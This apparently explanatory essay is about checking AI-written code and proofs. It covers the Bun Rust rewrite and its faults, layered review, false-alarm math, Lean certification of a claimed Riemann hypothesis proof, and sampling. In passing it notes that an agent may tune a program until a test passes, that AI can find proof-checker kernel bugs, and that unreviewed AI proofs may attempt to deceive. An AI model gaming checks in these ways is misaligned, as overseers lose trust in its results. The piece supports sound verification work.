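By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check that runs in every version of the program. Rust removes the equivalent check from the version users receive, so the step was lost too. Some web developers' pages then stopped updating properly as they edited them, although the version Bun's developers use to find bugs worked correctly. A reader comparing the two lines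 could easily approve them, and the AI reviewers had missed the fault.

In another case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit.

Outsiders also found problems. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report, public within two days of the merge, that some supposedly safe Rust code could refer to memory the program had already released. This is the kind of bug the move to Rust was meant to prevent. According to the weekly summary *2026 W20* (2026), Bun's developers soon added Miri, a tool that runs Rust code to detect such errors, and fixed a serious memory fault and several related ones. They also began feeding random input to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

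Later release notes don't show how many more faults came from the rewrite, because their totals don't separate translation mistakes from older bugs or problems in new features. The announcement *Bun 1.4* (2026), published when the Rust version became standard in August, reports over 2,900 fixes since version 1.3. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 in October.

The new version has held up well in use. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. Sumner writes that startup became 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Prisma, a database company that uses Bun in one of its products, found that the Rust version behaved better than the old one under Prisma's conditions. But it warned that the translated code still needed review and the sections exempt from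 Rust's safety rules needed auditing. Those sections made up about 4 percent of the code in July.

In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun since 2022, complains that the release had slipped repeatedly since early July and that the project had over 5,000 open pull requests. In one month a bot made 15,800 commits, while Sumner made 790. None of this shows that the translation was faulty. But old tests are a weaker check on new features, because nobody has yet written down the correct results for them, and people cannot read thousands of pull requests closely.

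### Layers of automatic checks

Few projects have a test suite like Bun's. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote in September 2026 that production code by Claude should meet a higher standard than code by people. In the post, which Willison quotes, Cherny lists the checks that Anthropic uses:

- many lint rules, which flag code that breaks a project's conventions or follows a pattern known to cause trouble
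- many tests, including some in which Claude tries out the whole program from end to end
- fuzzers, which try large numbers of unusual inputs to make the program fail, and which Claude helps to run every day
- automated reviews of the code and its security
- automated refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

These checks are useful together because they catch different faults. A fuzzer may find a crash that nobody thought to test for, but it won't normally detect that a shop's website is showing one customer another's orders, which a security review might. The checks also differ in how much they depend on a model's judgement. If a fuzzer crashes the program, developers can confirm the fault by repeating the crash, whereas a reviewing model's approval is only a judgement. Cherny gives no figures for how many faults each check catches or how many get past them all.

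In the Bun rewrite, AI reviewers caught many bugs before the merge, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Sumner gives neither the total number of real faults they found nor the number of false alarms, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate from his account. He believes that the reviewer should be separate from the writer because the writer is biased towards getting its code accepted. That would fit Deng and colleagues' finding that asking an agent to review its own changes hardly reduced security flaws, but Sumner did not compare separate review with self-review.

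The measured accuracy of checking depends heavily on the task. Yang and colleagues' best checker caught most of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports and raised few false alarms. But when AI checked live web applications, reviewers could not confirm nearly half of the possible flaws it reported.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as the code improves. Let p be the share of changes with a defect and c the share of defects that the reviewer catches, as before, and let f be the chance that it wrongly flags a sound change. The share of its alarms that are real is:

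pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a reviewer flags 80 percent of defective changes and 10 percent of sound ones. If 10 of every 100 changes are defective, it raises on average 8 real alarms and 9 false ones. If only one is defective, it raises on average 0.8 real alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 is real. The reviewer is no worse in the second case, but developers have more reason to ignore it. A second check that can confirm an alarm, such as a test that reproduces the bug, makes the reviewer much more useful.

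### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step against basic rules of logic. Until recently, writing one took enormous effort. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, although it had 13 million lines, compared with 500,000 for the Kepler proof.

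People and models write Lean proofs using commands that can each stand for many steps. Lean expands these commands into a complete record, in which every step relies on a rule, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks the record. If a step concludes B from the fact that A implies B, the kernel checks for a proof that A implies B and a proof of A, and confirms that A means exactly the same thing in both. It rejects the step if either proof is missing or wrong.

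Lean's kernel checks the finished record of a proof, regardless of who wrote it or how convincing it looks, so nearly all of Lean's other software can contain mistakes without making a false theorem pass. A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that discoveries of such bugs spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them, but that he has not seen an agent exploit one unless somebody asked it to.

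Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Soon there was an important proof to check with these tools. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. Reading the code at a line a second,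 day and night, would take more than six months.

Lean's community certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people had tried.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that formal statement.
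4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The statement came from Mathlib, the large shared library that most Lean proofs build on, where experts had examined it carefully. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. Like Bun's tests, the statement predated the AI's work, and the AI could not adjust it to suit the result.

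On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the next day, including a five-hour run with six kernels. Both the short proof and the long one prove the same five statements, which cover the original hypothesis and a generalised form of it, so nobody had to compare the two proofs.

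### What people still have to check

A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to check that the theorem as written is the one they meant. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version looks right and compiles, but it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean version is false.

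People would soon notice that mistake, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone mistakenly limits a theorem to numbers that are both odd and even, the theorem is true because no such numbers exist, and Lean will accept a proof that establishes nothing useful.

Many statements are much harder to check than Fermat's. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

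Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the one readers care about. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of the theorems in its October release, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The reported share of papers with a computer-checked proof of their main result, 42 percent, is therefore probably too high.

People also have to check the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one. A file that declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard ones in the Riemann proof. In August 2026 Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a registry of verified theorems, partly because readers who don't know Lean find such checks difficult. The manual section *Validating a Lean Proof*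 advises the strictest checks for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, and treats them as possible attempts to deceive the reader.

A proof may pass every check and still not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. That may not matter to someone who only needs to rely on the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians also want to know which idea made the proof work and whether it could solve other problems. Rubinstein started a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long, but it still left thirteen of the necessary claims unproved and took some results directly from the Lean code.

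Sernau's team also made a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one, so shortening a proof is not the same as making it understandable.

### Why most work cannot have such a proof

Software rarely has a complete specification, an exact description of everything it should and should not do. A shop owner, for example, might ask for a page of past orders without mentioning that strangers must not see them. To prove the page correct, someone would have to write down that rule and every other rule that matters, and the proof would not cover any rule they forgot.

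Some properties cannot be stated exactly. Lalit Maganti, who used AI to build a set of tools for the database SQLite, found that the AI struggled when there was no objective way to check the answer, even on problems he understood well. A developer can check code by compiling it and running tests, but has no such test for good design. Willison recounts that Maganti built a working prototype, then threw it away and started again because its overall design was incoherent.

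Formal proof works for small, critical parts of a program. One example on the Lean project's website is Cedar, a language that Amazon's cloud business uses for rules about who may access what. Amazon's engineers built a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that the model has certain security properties. They then ran the model and the real program on the same inputs and compared the results. The proof covers every possible case in the model, but the comparison checks the real program only on the inputs that somebody tries.

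In science, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that an equation follows from a theory, but an experiment might still fail because of a badly calibrated instrument or an unrepresentative sample, neither of which Lean can inspect. A scientist could enter "the detector was working" as an assumption, and Lean would accept whatever follows from it, but someone would still have to test the detector to find out whether the assumption is true.

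### Cheaper checks

People without a large test suite or a formal proof can still read some of the work. They can sensibly start with the parts where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that handle payments or decide who may see private data. Sumner read much of the new Bun code next to the old and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

A random sample serves another purpose, because it shows how good the unread work is likely to be. If a share p of all changes is defective, the chance of picking m changes at random and finding them all sound is:

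(1 − p)^m

If 10 percent of changes are defective, the chance of reading 30 and finding them all sound is only about 4 percent. Thirty sound changes in a row are therefore good evidence that fewer than one in ten of the rest are defective. Showing that fewer than one in 100 are defective would take about 300 sound changes in a row. This assumes that the reader recognises a defect on sight, which is hardest for the kinds of faults that got into Bun.

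Reproducing a known result is often the check that takes the least effort. Schwartz caught serious errors by comparing Claude's formulas with simpler ones he already trusted. Similarly, a data analyst can hide an artificial signal in the data and see whether the agent's program finds it. Passing such a test shows that the method can work, but it may still fail on a new problem that differs in an important way. The test also has to be separate from the agent's earlier work, or the agent may adjust the program until it gives the expected answer.

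A second person helps most when the two people do different jobs. In the Datasette audit, for example, one wrote the test for a flaw and the other wrote the fix. Agreement between two people is much weaker evidence if both only approved the same convincing summary.

Real use exposes faults that nobody thought to look for, but how quickly depends on how often the software is used. Suppose a fault appears once in every million uses. It will probably show up within days in a program used a million times a day, but will take about 19 years on average in one used 1,000 times a week. A few months without a reported fault are therefore much better evidence of reliability for a program like Bun than for a laboratory's data-analysis script. Real use is also a poor test of security.

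### Does somebody have to read every line?

Willison said in August 2026 that reading every line was never the best way to validate a change, although he accepts that it is sometimes necessary. The Bun rewrite supports his view, because no reader could have checked as much as the 1.4 million test assertions did, and some of the faults that got through were very hard to spot by reading the code.

But reading can reveal problems that nobody has written a check for, such as the flaw in Claude's LOG_WARNING code and the flaws METR's maintainers found in changes that had passed every test.

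Armin Ronacher's argument about shared understanding gives another reason to read the code, even when it is correct. Automatic checks can show that a program works today, but an engineer still has to know where to look when something fails.

Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different benefits of review. A strong set of tests usually finds errors better than a tired reader does. But there is no good substitute yet for having somebody read at least the important parts of a program to judge its design, notice missing requirements and keep the team familiar with it.

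People can still read what agents write if they limit what they ask for. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, recommends having agents write no more code each day than the team can review. He also recommends writing the parts that define the system's overall structure by hand. Willison is not convinced that writing by hand is the answer, but agrees that teams need to find a new balance between speed and careful thought. In March 2026 he had also advised programmers never to send colleagues a pull request with code they had not reviewed themselves, because a colleague would then have to do that work.
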